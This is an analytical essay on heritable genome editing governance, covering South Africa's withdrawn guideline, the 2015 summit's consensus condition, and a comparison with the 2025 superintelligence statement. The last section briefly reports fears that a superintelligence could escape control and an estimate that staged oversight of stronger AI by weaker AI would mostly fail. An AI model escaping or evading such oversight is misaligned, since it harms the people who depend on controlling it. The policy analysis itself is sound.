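Both sides appeal to what Parliament intended. Five critics of the section, led by the geneticist Michèle Ramsay of Wits University in Johannesburg, think it was plainly meant to prevent births after genetic manipulation, though they also write that nobody had conceived of heritable editing when the Act was drafted (Ramsay, Pepper and colleagues, 2025, replying to Thaldar in the same journal). Thaldar's group thinks Parliament was reacting to Dolly, the cloned sheep, and that genome editing was not a live ethical issue at the time. Neither account is quite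 right, because the Oviedo Convention had prohibited heritable changes in 1997. Legislators in 2003 could therefore have had them in mind, but there is no clear sign that they did.

The lawyers and ethicists have not been very consistent. According to Thaldar and colleagues, the 2020 survey of national policies by Françoise Baylis and her colleagues recorded no relevant law in South Africa. In 2024 Baylis and the survey's South African collaborator, Jantina de Vries, both said that the Act prohibited heritable editing. Thaldar's group had called the law on clinical use "uncertain" in 2022. The University of Cape Town's *Let's not move fast and break things* (2025) reports that De Vries has written that most South African legal scholars find the permissive reading unconvincing. She may be right, but she is a party to the dispute, and the article gives no count. No court has ruled on the question.

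A second conflict concerns the 14-day rule. The Act lets the health minister permit research on embryos up to 14 days old, and the Council's section required researchers to obey that limit. But the section also required them to monitor people born after the research, which implies that the embryos would develop past 14 days. Thaldar's group answers that once a clinic transfers an embryo, the law treats it as part of the pregnant woman, so the rules on human participants apply instead. The group compares this to an ultrasound study of a pregnancy, which it says is not considered embryo research. The comparison works for the months after the transfer, but it is less useful for the editing, which takes place in a laboratory on an embryo that the researchers intend to keep alive past the limit.

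### Twenty-nine people and thirteen proposals

Before the Council wrote its section, South Africa had some evidence of public views from Thaldar's own group, which published a plan for a virtual public deliberation in 2021 (Thaldar, Townsend and colleagues, *A virtual deliberative public engagement study on heritable genome editing*). The method resembles the citizens' juries held elsewhere, except that participants had to pass an exam first.

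*A deliberative public engagement study on heritable human genome editing* (Thaldar, Shozi and colleagues, 2022) reports that Facebook advertisements brought in 2,474 people, of whom 1,205 were eligible. Candidates studied background material and then had to answer every question correctly in an exam they could retake without limit. Some took it more than a hundred times, so the researchers kept only the 70 who had passed within ten attempts. They chose 30 of these, partly at random, for a mix of race, gender, education, age and religion. One withdrew, and the remaining 29 met on Zoom over three evenings for about eight hours in all.

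Each evening the participants talked in small groups, reported back, and voted on four or five proposals. Facilitators encouraged them to look for consensus but did not require it. Every proposal began "Provided that it is safe and effective", and participants chose whether the law should let parents use editing for a given purpose always, on certain conditions, or never. They also voted a week before the meetings and a week after.

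| Purpose | "Always" a week before | "Always" a week after |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Preventing a serious inherited disease | 65% | 93% |
| Preventing Down's syndrome | 45% | 79% |
| Preventing deafness or blindness | 66% | 79% |
| Preventing a less serious inherited disease | 24% | 38% |
| Preventing albinism | 21% | 28% |
| Immunity to TB | 38% | 59% |
| Immunity to HIV | 41% | 59% |
| Immunity to flu or colds | 14% | 24% |

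Only two of the 29 participants opposed editing for immunity to TB in every circumstance, and five opposed it for HIV. Opposition to editing against Covid-19 rose from 24 to 41 percent during the study, and just over half rejected it for flu and colds. Larger majorities rejected every form of enhancement. Most of those who accepted editing against albinism also wanted campaigns against stigma.

Support rose after discussion, but the group was not representative of South Africans. Its members had answered an advertisement, wanted to learn about genome editing, and were free on three evenings. Eight were atheists or agnostics and ten were Christians, whereas most South Africans are Christian. Religious people tend to be less supportive in surveys elsewhere. Nearly half the group were under 30. The researchers said in 2022 that they were not projecting the results onto a population, but by 2025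 Thaldar and colleagues were calling the study the "first and only reflection of societal views of South Africans" on the subject.

Ramsay's group objected that the study assumed the technique would be safe and did not explore how well participants understood the science. The exam and the geneticist on call are a fair answer to the second objection. The first is harder to dismiss, because people who accept a safe technique have not said how much risk they would accept, and a real trial would raise that question. No nationally representative survey existed when the Council acted, though *Public opinion survey on heritable human genome editing in South Africa* sets out a plan for an opinion study.

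Thaldar's group doesn't think society's agreement should be decisive. In its 2022 paper, the group called attempts at a true societal consensus "bound to fail" and argued that public opinion alone, even if unanimous, could not legitimately limit fundamental rights. In 2025 it applied this argument to a High Court ruling that struck down a ban on choosing a baby's sex for non-medical reasons. It argued that if editing became safe, the constitution would entitle parents to use it, even for intelligence or athletic ability. Most of the study's participants had rejected those uses. The group can consistently hold that rights outweigh opinion, but then the participants' support for treating disease adds little to its constitutional case.

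### Objections and withdrawal

Few people outside the ethics committees noticed the new section for months. In September 2024 Katie Hasson of the Center for Genetics and Society told a conference in Pretoria by video link that no country had legalized heritable editing, and an audience member contradicted her (Center for Genetics and Society, *South Africa Does Not Allow Heritable Human Genome Editing*). Baylis and Hasson (2024), in *South Africa amended its research guidelines*, then warned that the new wording had put the country on "an ethical precipice". They compared its criteria with those of the 2018 Hong Kong summit and noted that the summit's list no longer included "broad societal consensus" (copy on allAfrica).

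The Council's chair, Penelope Engel-Hills, replied in November that neither the Act nor the guidelines legalized heritable editing for therapy, because the Act's cloning section prohibited it. She said the guidelines offered a framework for ethical reasoning, not legal rules. She was right that a guideline cannot repeal a statute. But the Council had described the guidelines as binding in their text, and her answer leaves unclear why it had written rules for monitoring children whose conception she now considered a crime.

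The objections went beyond the legal conflict. Baylis thought any talk of legalization was premature. Ramsay and her co-authors wanted the whole section deleted because they thought it blurred the line between laboratory research and starting a pregnancy. Susan Hall, a bioethicist at Stellenbosch University, was more open to editing to prevent disease but worried about "helicopter research", in which foreign scientists run a study and leave without properly involving local ones (Daily Maverick). But Bonginkosi Shozi, who had worked on the deliberative study, argued in *South Africa's new research guidelines are not a green light* that the Council had done well to leave the question open.

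On 11 December 2024 the Southern African Society for Human Genetics held an indaba, a discussion meeting, for more than 115 geneticists, health professionals, lawyers and ethicists. BioNews' *Germline genome editing should be prohibited say South African research society* reports that the society wanted the guidelines changed and said that readers should not take them to permit heritable editing "just because they don't explicitly prohibit it". Thaldar's group complained that four of the five panelists soon afterwards co-wrote the editorial against the section, and that the society had invited none of the section's defenders onto the panel. Council members at the meeting promised to amend the section through consultation.

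The Council removed the seven conditions before the national consultation. The document history gives the reason as "pending further national stakeholder engagement" and dates the change to March 2025. Thaldar and colleagues place it in July, which suggests that the Council did little to announce it. A short paragraph about "ongoing debates" and the need for engagement replaced the conditions and was still there in the May 2026 version.

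In the guidelines, the Council did not give illegality or danger as its reason for withdrawing the section. If it had been confident in its chair's reading of the Act, it could have replaced the section with a one-sentence ban. Lack of consultation was the only fault both sides accepted, since Thaldar's group also called the process problematic. The people who persuaded the Council to withdraw the section were mostly experts too. Relying on experts is easier to excuse in this case, because withdrawing a permission that was granted without consultation is less drastic than granting one.

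The effect of the withdrawal depends on whether the Act bans heritable editing, which is unresolved. If it does, the withdrawal removed no protection. If it does not, as Thaldar's group argues, a proposed trial would still need ethics approval but would no longer have to meet the special requirements for medical need and long-term monitoring.

### The Pretoria dialogue

The promised engagement began in October 2026 with a national dialogue at the University of Pretoria, which Michael Pepper's research institute hosted as the opening of a conference on cell and gene therapy. According to Wits University's *South Africa weighs the science and ethics of heritable genome editing* (2026), the main question was under what circumstances, "if any", the country should allow heritable editing, and for what purposes. The participants also discussed who should decide. Pepper and Ramsay, who had both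 signed the editorial against the section, spoke, but this time Thaldar and his colleague Sheetal Soni did too. Janet Early, an advocate (a courtroom lawyer), led the discussions.

Ramsay and Janine Scholefield, of the state research council CSIR, explained why nobody can yet check every cell of an edited embryo. The speakers also addressed editing for immunity, the purpose that had made the South African section different. Protecting a population this way would require IVF, editing and embryo transfer on a very large scale, often without a known gene to target, when vaccines and other preventive measures already exist. This weakens one argument that had impressed participants in the deliberative study, that immunity to HIV and TB might save the health system money.

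Thaldar and Soni asked for a legislative process that did not presume an outcome. The dialogue, a session at a gene therapy conference, reached no decision. Its published takeaways were that the country needs wider public deliberation before deciding whether to proceed, and that future guidance should address the legal uncertainty and include varied public and patient views. They contain no timetable or method for choosing whom to consult. The session could start the public deliberation the speakers wanted, but was not a substitute for it.

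The Council's replacement paragraph requires engagement but doesn't require agreement. Under its literal wording, the Council could hold hearings across the country, find most people opposed, and still restore the section. It could also hear strong support and keep heritable editing out of the guidelines, and nobody could show that it had broken its promise. It has not said whether it would look for a majority, the absence of serious objections, or only a fuller record of views. Parliament could settle the legal dispute by amending section 57, but the Council would still have to decide what its consultation had found. The current members' term runs from 2023 to 2026, so people who neither wrote nor withdrew the section may have to make that decision.

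## Whether the consensus condition was dropped

Later committees left the 2015 consensus condition out of their new lists of requirements without recording the change or giving a reason, so readers have to compare the lists to see that it is missing. By contrast, when South Africa's Council removed its rules on heritable editing, it recorded the change and a reason in the guidelines.

### The requirements side by side

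| Document | What must be true of society before use | Who judges it | Level |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Washington summit, December 2015 | "Broad societal consensus" on the proposed use | Nobody named | Each use, but unclear whether in one country or worldwide |
| US National Academies committee, 2017 | Reassessment with "participation and input by the public" | A regulator | A country, then each trial |
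| Nuffield working party, July 2018 | Enough opportunity for "societal debate", and no unmitigated harm to groups | Parliament, then the fertility regulator | A country, then each case |
| Hong Kong summit, November 2018 | "Attention to societal effects" | Nobody named | A country |
| International Commission, 2020 | "Extensive societal dialogue" | The country's lawmakers | A country |
| London summit, 2023 | Legal sanction, with the debate not yet "concluded" | A legislature or regulator | A country |

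The 2015 committee asked for a result, broad societal consensus, while most later committees asked for an activity, such as input, debate or dialogue, which organizers can complete whatever people conclude. There are two partial exceptions. The International Commission used the word "approval" in its explanation but not in its recommendation. The legal sanction required in London is also a result, but a government can achieve it by an ordinary vote.

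The 2015 committee had a reason to look beyond one country. In its statement, published by the National Academies, it warned that edits "would not remain within any single community or country". Every later committee nevertheless left the decision to individual countries, probably because no legislature or regulator covers the whole world.

### Who ruled on consensus

People with a role in the summits have judged at least three times whether the 2015 conditions had been met. The organizing committee did so in 2015, and Baltimore did so on stage in Hong Kong. Baltimore and Lovell-Badge did so again in their retrospective on the three summits, noting in a parenthesis that the conditions have still not been met.

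All of these rulings were negative, and only the 2015 committee cited any evidence about society, namely the national bans. Ruling that there is no consensus takes little evidence, because nobody has to say how much agreement would be enough. Ruling that there is one would require setting that threshold first, and nobody with authority has done so in eleven years.

According to the Royal Society's *Heritable genome editing not yet ready to be tried safely and effectively* (2020), the International Commission found that no editing technology had yet met its standard for precision. The Commission made no finding about societal consensus, which was outside its task.

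### Who sat on the committees

A change of authors can partly explain how the 2017 report differs from the 2015 statement, since only two of the report's 22 authors had signed that statement. This explanation is much weaker for Hong Kong. Baltimore, Daley, Doudna, Lovell-Badge and Pei were among the twelve people who required consensus in 2015, and all five signed the 2018 Hong Kong statement, which has no such requirement.

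Biologists did not crowd out the ethicists either, since the membership list that the National Academies published with the Hong Kong committee's statement shows that four of the 14 members worked in law, politics or ethics. They were Charo, Merchant, Kazuto Kato of Osaka University and Xiaomei Zhai, who directed a bioethics center in China. Baylis and Ossorio, the two 2015 signers who were not scientists, were both absent. Baylis had been the condition's most persistent defender, and Charo, who was new to the committee, soon criticized the condition in print.

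Baylis returned for the third summit and Charo stayed. The National Academies' *Planning Committee Named for the Third International Summit on Human Genome Editing* (2021) lists 18 members, including Michèle Ramsay, who later led the criticism of South Africa's guideline. Twelve of the 18 were new to the summits. In *The Planning Committee for the Third Summit*, the Center for Genetics and Society, an advocacy group, counted four people who had been on all three committees: Lovell-Badge, Baltimore, Daley and Doudna. Doudna was not among the 17 members when the summit met.

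The London committee therefore included both Baylis and Charo when it left consensus off its list. Two weeks later, in a commentary, Baylis welcomed the committee's return to the question of "whether" and hoped it would encourage people to work toward a consensus. She conceded that they might never reach one, but thought everyone would be better off for trying. Her signature on the London statement is weak evidence that she had given up the condition, and the same caution applies to the five who signed in Hong Kong.

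The Center for Genetics and Society had earlier examined six projects: the first two summits, the 2017 and 2020 reports, a revision of the stem cell society's guidelines, and the WHO panel. It counted 123 organizers, authors and reviewers, of whom 25 had worked on more than one project and Lovell-Badge on all six. The center called this an "echo chamber". Its total is approximate because it lists 12 authors for the 2017 committee instead of 22.

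About four in five of these people took part only once, and those who took part more often included Baylis and Lander, so overlap alone cannot explain why the conclusions were so similar. The overlap matters more for the consensus condition, because some of the same people set the condition, left it out of a later statement and judged whether anyone had met it.

### What 61 ethics statements asked for

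The review of ethics statements that Daley cited in Hong Kong is the best evidence of how common the condition was among expert bodies. It covers 61 documents from 2015 to early 2018, and a table shows what each group expressly asked for.

| What the group expressly did | Statements out of 61 |
| --- | --- |
| Raised safety concerns | 57 |
| Encouraged public input | 48 |
| Called for a moratorium | 9 |
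| Encouraged societal consensus | 5 |

One of the five is the 2015 summit statement. The others came from the European Academies Science Advisory Council, the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences, a Latin American workshop on CRISPR, and, jointly, the American and Japanese gene therapy societies. All five also encouraged public input, so 43 groups asked for public input but not consensus. One of the 43, a California stem cell agency, expressly rejected societal consensus in its draft recommendations.

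About two-thirds of the groups judged heritable editing impermissible at the time, so the small number does not mean that most were relaxed about it. The Council of Europe, whose treaty bans it, had no reason to ask for a consensus in favor of going ahead. The coding also treats silence and ambiguity alike, so a short company announcement that never mentioned the subject gets the same mark as the 2017 report, which quoted the condition without adopting it.

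The first summit's statement was unusual in requiring consensus. Most other bodies already asked for input or dialogue, as the later committees did. Baylis was right that the 2017 committee departed from the summit statement, but its position was in line with most expert opinion.

### Dropped, updated or still in force

The simplest account is that the later committees dropped the condition without giving an argument for doing so. On 28 November 2018, the day the Hong Kong organizers issued their statement, campaigners raised the condition with them in the *Civil society statement to the organizers of the Second International Summit* (2018). It called the consensus requirement a "key provision" that He Jiankui had violated, and said the 2015 statement had been meant to reassure the public that scientists could regulate themselves. The organizers may have finished their text before they saw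 the campaigners' statement.

One member, Charo, did offer an argument afterwards. She wrote, in a passage quoted in Baylis's 2019 essay, that critics of the Hong Kong statement had "weaponized the language" of consensus to demand an indefinite moratorium without describing what consensus would look like. She had a point, though the 2015 committee had not described it either. But her committee could have made that argument in its own statement, so that readers would have known it was changing the requirement.

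In their December 2018 editorial, the presidents of the two American academies and the Chinese academy called for a "broad scientific consensus". They did want an agreement that included society as a whole, but Baylis reads them as seeking agreement on how to proceed, having already settled whether to proceed.

Baltimore and Lovell-Badge do not think the organizers abandoned anything. They describe the Hong Kong statement as an update of the 2015 statement and write that such statements are not "set in stone" and should change as science and society's concerns do. In support, they quote the 2015 committee's advice to revisit the clinical use of germline editing regularly. They could also have cited the Nuffield working party's reasons for preferring debate, which the Hong Kong committee was free to adopt.

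The advice they quote does not quite support them. It most naturally means that someone should check from time to time whether the two conditions hold, not that the conditions should be rewritten. The Hong Kong committee justified moving on by citing the progress of the previous three years and the discussions at the summit, but it didn't claim that people had come closer to agreeing.

A new committee was free to set new requirements, but an update is only useful if readers can tell what has changed. In their retrospective, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge quote the 2015 conditions in full, then passages from the 2018 and 2023 statements, but do not mention that consensus appears only in the 2015 conditions.

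Their chapter is also the best evidence for the opposite view, that the condition never stopped applying. It points out that the 2015 conditions are still unmet, which would be odd if the later statements had replaced them. The academy presidents also seem to have returned to the condition. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Rigorous Pathway or Runaway Train?*, which is otherwise very critical of them, reports that they later thought better of their editorial and affirmed a commitment to waiting for broad societal consensus.

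Others still treated the condition as a standing rule. Sheldon Krimsky, a scholar of science policy, listed ten ways in which He Jiankui had violated ethics. According to Baylis, Krimsky relied on the 2015 statement for the "international consensus" that He had broken, although the Hong Kong statement was already out. In 2020 a group of scholars and campaigners issued the Geneva Statement, in which they demanded broad societal consensus before any decision on whether to allow heritable editing, according to the Center for Genetics and Society's *The “Geneva Statement” Calls for Course Correction on Heritable Genome Editing*. Their demand is closer to Baylis's version of the condition than to the 2015 wording, which concerned each proposed use.

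No rule settles whether the condition was dropped. Each organizing committee existed for one meeting and had no authority over the next, so its statement matters only as long as people rely on it. People still rely on the consensus condition, mainly to condemn He Jiankui or to oppose heritable editing. But it is on none of the lists of requirements from 2017, 2020 and 2023. The academies' committees dropped it as a requirement for going ahead and never explained why.

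### What the condition achieved

In their retrospective, Baltimore and Lovell-Badge wrote that they knew of no attempt at heritable editing since He Jiankui's, but that scientists cannot monitor the whole world. They were "reluctant to credit the summit statements for this restraint".

Their reluctance is justified, especially for the consensus condition. The 2015 committee required both safety and consensus, and no proposed use of heritable editing has yet been safe enough for a lack of consensus to be the deciding reason for holding back. The condition's disappearance from later lists has therefore not yet let anyone go ahead.

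Technical difficulty has probably restrained careful researchers the most. It did not restrain He, who, in the two authors' words, showed the "relative ease" of heritable editing, "albeit very badly". A doctor willing to do it badly can still do it, but most people with the necessary skills have a reputation or a license to lose, and so have good reason to wait for a method that works.

Mitochondrial replacement gives some idea of what happens when a technique that makes heritable changes is ready sooner. Baylis recounts that a New York clinic created an embryo with replaced mitochondria, but the transfer and the birth, in April 2016, took place in Mexico to avoid breaking American law. A clinic in Kyiv followed in 2017, using a version of the method to treat infertility, and reported more births later. In January 2019 a Spanish and Greek team announced a pregnancy. Britain, where clinics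 could legally use the technique, had reported no births by then. American law moved the procedure to another country without preventing it, and its purpose soon widened from avoiding disease to treating infertility.

Laws against heritable editing apply more widely, since most countries with a relevant policy prohibit it and China has added a criminal penalty since He's experiment. When a speaker in London mentioned the 70 countries with prohibitions, another panelist interjected that even more have none. Biopolitical Times called the remark misleading, because scientists in relatively few places do most of the research. That reply is fair for research laboratories but less reassuring about fertility clinics, which can send a patient abroad for the embryo transfer.

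Professional sanction did not prevent He's experiment, because the people who knew of his plans did not stop him. It worked afterward, in that any scientist tempted to repeat the experiment now knows that it ended in condemnation and prison. The 2015 statement made the condemnation easier, but the organizers did not need the consensus condition to condemn him, since none of the four flaws they listed in Hong Kong concerned society's agreement.

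Researchers are reducing the technical difficulty, as the 2026 base editing studies show, while laws and professional habits have changed more slowly. Preventive, the San Francisco company, says it will wait until the method is safe, which was the first condition of 2015, but that promise does not commit it to waiting for the public to agree. If laboratories solve mosaicism and the remaining off-target problems, a sponsor could meet the safety condition while the public was still divided. Consensus would then, for the first time, be the only one of the two conditions left to meet before a clinic could start a pregnancy.

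## The 2025 superintelligence statement compared with the 2015 clause

On 22 October 2025, almost ten years after the Washington summit, a group of scientists and public figures called for a ban on developing superintelligence, to be lifted only if two conditions were met. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that day that the appeal was organized by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of powerful technologies.

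In a single sentence, the signatories call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence" that stays in place at least until there is "broad scientific consensus" that developers will build it "safely and controllably", and until there is "strong public buy-in". The first condition corresponds to the safety condition of 2015, and the second to the societal consensus condition.

### Who signed

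The first signers included the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, five Nobel laureates, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the evangelical leader Johnnie Moore, a papal adviser on AI, and Prince Harry and Meghan. Steve Bannon and Susan Rice, from opposite sides of American politics, both signed. The institute named them in its press release, now on its website as Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. The twelve signers of 2015 were a much narrower group, mostly scientists.

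The *Statement on Superintelligence* had 32,214 signatures within days, according to the blogger Zvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*. The Future of Life Institute's page for the statement later listed 71,390, including 5,000 from a copy of the petition by the campaign group Ekō. Elsewhere on its website, the institute gives a total of 134,015. The institute's two totals may date from different times or include different partner petitions. Both are large for a petition, but signers are self-selected, so neither measures public opinion.

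### What the conditions mean to the people behind them

The institute defined superintelligence in a paragraph above the statement, but it did not define "broad" or "strong" there, or name anyone to judge whether the conditions are met.

Its president, the MIT physicist and AI researcher Max Tegmark, gave more detail in a podcast debate with Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. In Shapira's transcript, *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Tegmark proposes an "FDA for AI". A company would have to make a quantitative case that its system would not, for example, help terrorists build biological weapons or overthrow the US government. Independent scientists with no financial stake would then decide whether the benefits to the American people outweighed the harms.

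Tegmark's scheme would be a workable way to regulate AI, but it leaves out both conditions in the statement. The FDA can approve a drug without a consensus among scientists in general, and it does not ask whether the public wants the drug. Under his scheme, a superintelligence could reach the market with one expert panel's approval, even if most scientists had doubts and most people objected. Tegmark, who heads the institute that organized the statement, described the scheme within about two months of the statement's launch. He may have meant it as a first step, since he also said he would be happy to start with "one very light requirement".

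Anthony Aguirre, the institute's executive director, came closest to explaining how anyone would measure buy-in. He wrote in the press release that nobody developing these systems had asked humanity whether it approved. "We did – and they think it's unacceptable," he wrote, referring to a poll of 2,000 Americans.

The statement asks for a prohibition, though Russell described the proposal as "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", but a requirement for adequate safety measures. Tegmark acknowledged that the signers had different reasons for wanting a prohibition. Mullen feared losing control of the technology, others feared that it would make workers dependent on handouts, and some religious leaders thought it would harm human dignity. Proof that a superintelligence was controllable would address Mullen's fear but not the religious leaders' objection, which only the buy-in condition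 allows for.

### The two texts side by side

| | Washington summit, 2015 | Superintelligence statement, 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What the authors asked for | Restraint by professionals, who would be "irresponsible" to proceed | A legal prohibition |
| What would stop | Starting a pregnancy; laboratory research could continue | Development itself |
| Test of safety | Safety and efficacy issues "resolved", with benefits and alternatives weighed | Broad consensus among scientists |
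| Test of society's view | "Broad societal consensus" | "Strong public buy-in" |
| What a decision covers | One proposed use | A whole class of systems |
| Review | "On a regular basis" | None |
| Who decides that the conditions hold | Nobody named | Nobody named |

Nobody could tell when the 2015 pause would be over, whereas everyone can see when a legislature repeals a legal prohibition. But a legislature can repeal a law for any reason. Unless the law includes the 2025 statement's two conditions, and perhaps even then, they would be a standard that campaigners hold lawmakers to.

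The ban on development is the largest difference. In 2015, researchers could edit embryos in a dish because the harm the committee feared began with a pregnancy. Tegmark and other signers fear that a superintelligence could escape control before anyone decided to release it, so waiting until it is ready would be too late. But a ban on development would leave scientists with less evidence for judging safety. The signers did not specify where research ends and development begins. Zvi, who signed, reads the statement narrowly, as a ban on any step with a substantial chance of directly bringing a superintelligence into being. On that reading, companies could keep building ordinary AI.

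The 2025 statement asks for consensus among scientists rather than across society, and for "buy-in" from the public. Buy-in is weaker than consensus, because it usually means people accept a plan someone else has made. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee who signed the statement, remembered colleagues saying they needed to "sell the public" on human-level AI, or people would be angry and not let them build it. A company that succeeded could claim buy-in. But buy-in is easier to obtain and measure than the consensus Françoise Baylis wanted, and people are unlikely to read it as unanimity.

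The 2025 scientific condition also omits the part of the 2015 safety condition that required weighing benefits and alternatives. The institute's press release argued that specialized AI tools could deliver cures and clean energy without superintelligence. Under the 2015 wording, that alternative would count against going ahead, much as embryo testing counts against embryo editing. The 2025 statement would require scientists to agree only on safety and control, though the alternative could still influence the public.

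Finally, the 2015 committee wanted a separate agreement for each use of heritable gene editing, whereas a single public decision to accept superintelligence would cover medicine, warfare and advertising. That may be unavoidable, since the same system could do all three.

### The institute's poll

The institute published its poll alongside the statement. According to Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the polling firm questioned 2,000 American adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, with a margin of error of 2.2 percentage points. Respondents first read that superhuman AI would "significantly exceed the best human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks", for example in designing better AI systems. They also read that many researchers expected superhuman AI to follow quickly once AI matched human experts, that proponents promised enormous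 benefits, and that critics warned of extreme risks.

They then said how it should be developed, if at all. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30 percent chose never and 34 percent chose only once it is confirmed to be safe and controllable. The article discloses that the institute funds Transformer's publisher. The pollster described these two groups, 64 percent in total, as "not bought in". It classed 16 percent as ambiguous and another 16 percent as "bought in", meaning that they accepted development through normal business processes or as quickly as possible. The remaining 4 percent or so were presumably unsure.

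The Future of Life Institute described the 5 percent figure in two ways. *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) defines it as the share who wanted companies to develop the technology "as quickly as possible", while the press release defines it as the share who supported the "status quo of unregulated development". The 11 percent who chose normal business processes were arguably also accepting the status quo, so 16 percent is the fairer figure for support of the status quo.

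Tegmark then subtracted the 5 percent from 100 and announced that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". That figure includes people who were unsure, gave ambiguous answers or were content with normal business, so the poll supports a claim about 64 percent of respondents, not 95 percent.

The press release described the 64 percent as supporting a wait until there is "scientific agreement" on safety, but nearly half of that group wanted no superintelligence at all, and the pollster's description of the other option does not mention scientists. Neither option mentions public approval. The poll therefore shows wide opposition to going ahead now, but it did not test either of the statement's conditions. (The same figure, 64 percent, also appears for a separate question about an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe.)

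The poll can still show how much depends on the meaning of "strong public buy-in". If scientists agreed that superintelligence was safe, and everyone who had been waiting for that confirmation believed them, support would rise from 16 to 50 percent (16 + 34), not quite a majority. Adding all the ambiguous respondents would bring it to 66 percent, just short of two-thirds. Excluding the unsure would raise that to 69 percent (66/96), enough to meet a two-thirds rule. A rule that no more than a quarter of the public may be opposed would not be met in any of these cases, because 30 percent said never. As with the European surveys on embryo editing, someone has to set the threshold before seeing the results.

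Better information might not increase support. Bryson Gillette tested respondents on what current AI can do, and 72 percent of high scorers were not bought in, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But support for unrestricted development was unusually high among people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert (46 percent) and among AI workers (52 percent). Knowing what AI can do and working with it seem to push opinion in opposite directions. Many people probably also hold their views loosely, because the three most popular approaches to regulation included two very different ones, treating AI like pharmaceuticals and treating it like software.

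Respondents most often said that international scientific organizations, government regulators and independent scientific organizations should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI, with technology companies fourth. In 2016, Americans likewise preferred experts to politicians on gene editing. If a majority wants scientists to decide, a campaign that asks for public buy-in has to explain whether delegating the decision to them would count as buy-in.

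Polls in 2026 mostly concern regulation. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters, in which majorities of both parties preferred mandatory safety standards to deregulation and 86 percent wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. People who want an off switch may well accept a system that has one, so this result doesn't show support for prohibition. In July, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that adults had mixed views of what AI would mean for them and society. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports a later poll for Transformer, which found that voters wanted the next president to back a slowdown.

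Nothing in these results resembles strong buy-in for superintelligence, so the condition is unmet on any reasonable reading.

### Criticisms and replies

Ball mainly objected that "superintelligence" and "ban" are both vague. A law would have to define what it bans, and he expected any workable definition to include useful systems. He imagined a model that had largely solved mathematics, sped up several sciences and reasoned about law better than any person, and thought it could exist by about 2030 without posing the dangers Tegmark fears. The institute's own wording gives some support to his worry. The statement's page refers to "essentially all" cognitive tasks, and the press release to "most" of them. A regulator using "most" might have to ban systems years earlier.

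Tegmark replied that the vagueness was "not a bug, but a feature". He argued that people who wanted to ban child pornography did not first have to agree on when childhood ends. Their shared wish created the political will, and experts then worked out the details. He made the same argument about child labor. According to Zvi, the writer Scott Alexander also defended publishing a value first and the plans later. Zvi describes the aim as "common knowledge" that many people oppose building superintelligence.

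This is a good defense of a vague prohibition, but not of vague conditions for lifting one. The campaign against child labor had no clause about when child labor could resume. Ball said he would have kept quiet if the signers had simply opposed superintelligence forever. He objected to the condition for going ahead. This surprised Kokotajlo, who had assumed the clause was there to win over people like Ball.

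Other critics argue that the ban could never be lifted. A reader of Zvi's post asked whether any technology, from fire to cellphones, had ever met such criteria. DebateUS's *Debating Superintelligence*, a guide for student debaters, concludes that the statement "functionally encodes a permanent ban". Ball gave a reason to expect that the scientific condition could never be met. Nobody can find out whether a superintelligence is safe by speculating, he argued, so someone would have to build at least large parts of one and test it under constraint.

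Tegmark pointed to nuclear reactors, which by his account a company may not start building until it calculates that the risk of a meltdown is less than one in 10,000 years. The comparison shows that safety can come before construction, but reactor designers can do the calculation because they understand the physics. Tegmark and three students attempted a similar calculation for a leading proposal for controlling superintelligence, in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones in stages. They estimated that it would fail 92 percent of the time even in their most optimistic scenario. Tegmark sees this as the case for a prohibition, but it is also a reason to think the prohibition would last a long time. He does not seem to mind that, and said that building superintelligence safely in 20 years would be better than racing to build it in three.

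Zvi answered that nobody can prove a superintelligence safe, and that developers should reduce the risk to an acceptable level, as with most other things. That is sensible, but what counts as acceptable depends on values as well as science, so a scientific consensus alone could not settle it.

The third criticism concerns enforcement. Ball doubted that countries would cooperate, and thought that if they did, the one group with permission to do the research would hold a dangerous monopoly. Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, agreed with Ball and called the statement a "Stop AI" letter. Zvi objected that Ball and Krishnan had left only two options, a world authority with unchecked power or superintelligence as soon as anyone could build it. He also reports the reply that governments already ban unsafe technologies without concentrating power in this way.

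Tegmark argued that the Chinese Communist Party likes control too much to let a company build something that might overthrow it. His main evidence was Elon Musk's story about the "long faces" of Chinese officials whom Musk had warned. That is thin support for a claim that much of his case depends on. His argument from self-interest is better, because no government gains from losing control of its own country.

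These disputes stem from a disagreement about how likely catastrophe is. Tegmark put the chance of losing control at over 90 percent unless governments regulate AI in something like the way they regulate drugs. Ball put the chance of AI systems taking over and killing large numbers of people at about 0.01 percent. Almost any licensing scheme will seem too burdensome to someone who accepts Ball's figure, but worthwhile to someone who accepts Tegmark's. Ball also feared that a panel of stakeholders would block a beneficial system because it displaced workers. The buy-in condition would allow this, just as the 2015 condition would have allowed people to refuse safe editing for moral reasons. Whether this is a fault depends on whether the public should be able to veto safe technologies it does not want.

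### Who would judge safety under the 2026 bills

On 23 September 2026, US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence (Cappelletti, 2026, *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*). They define superintelligence as a system that exceeds human cognitive ability, or one that can plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Some violations could bring up to 20 years in prison. The bill would also pause the most advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules.

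The bill's ban has no conditions, so nobody would judge whether superintelligence had become safe. In this respect it resembles the Oviedo Convention's article on heritable changes. Cappelletti thought the bill was unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress.

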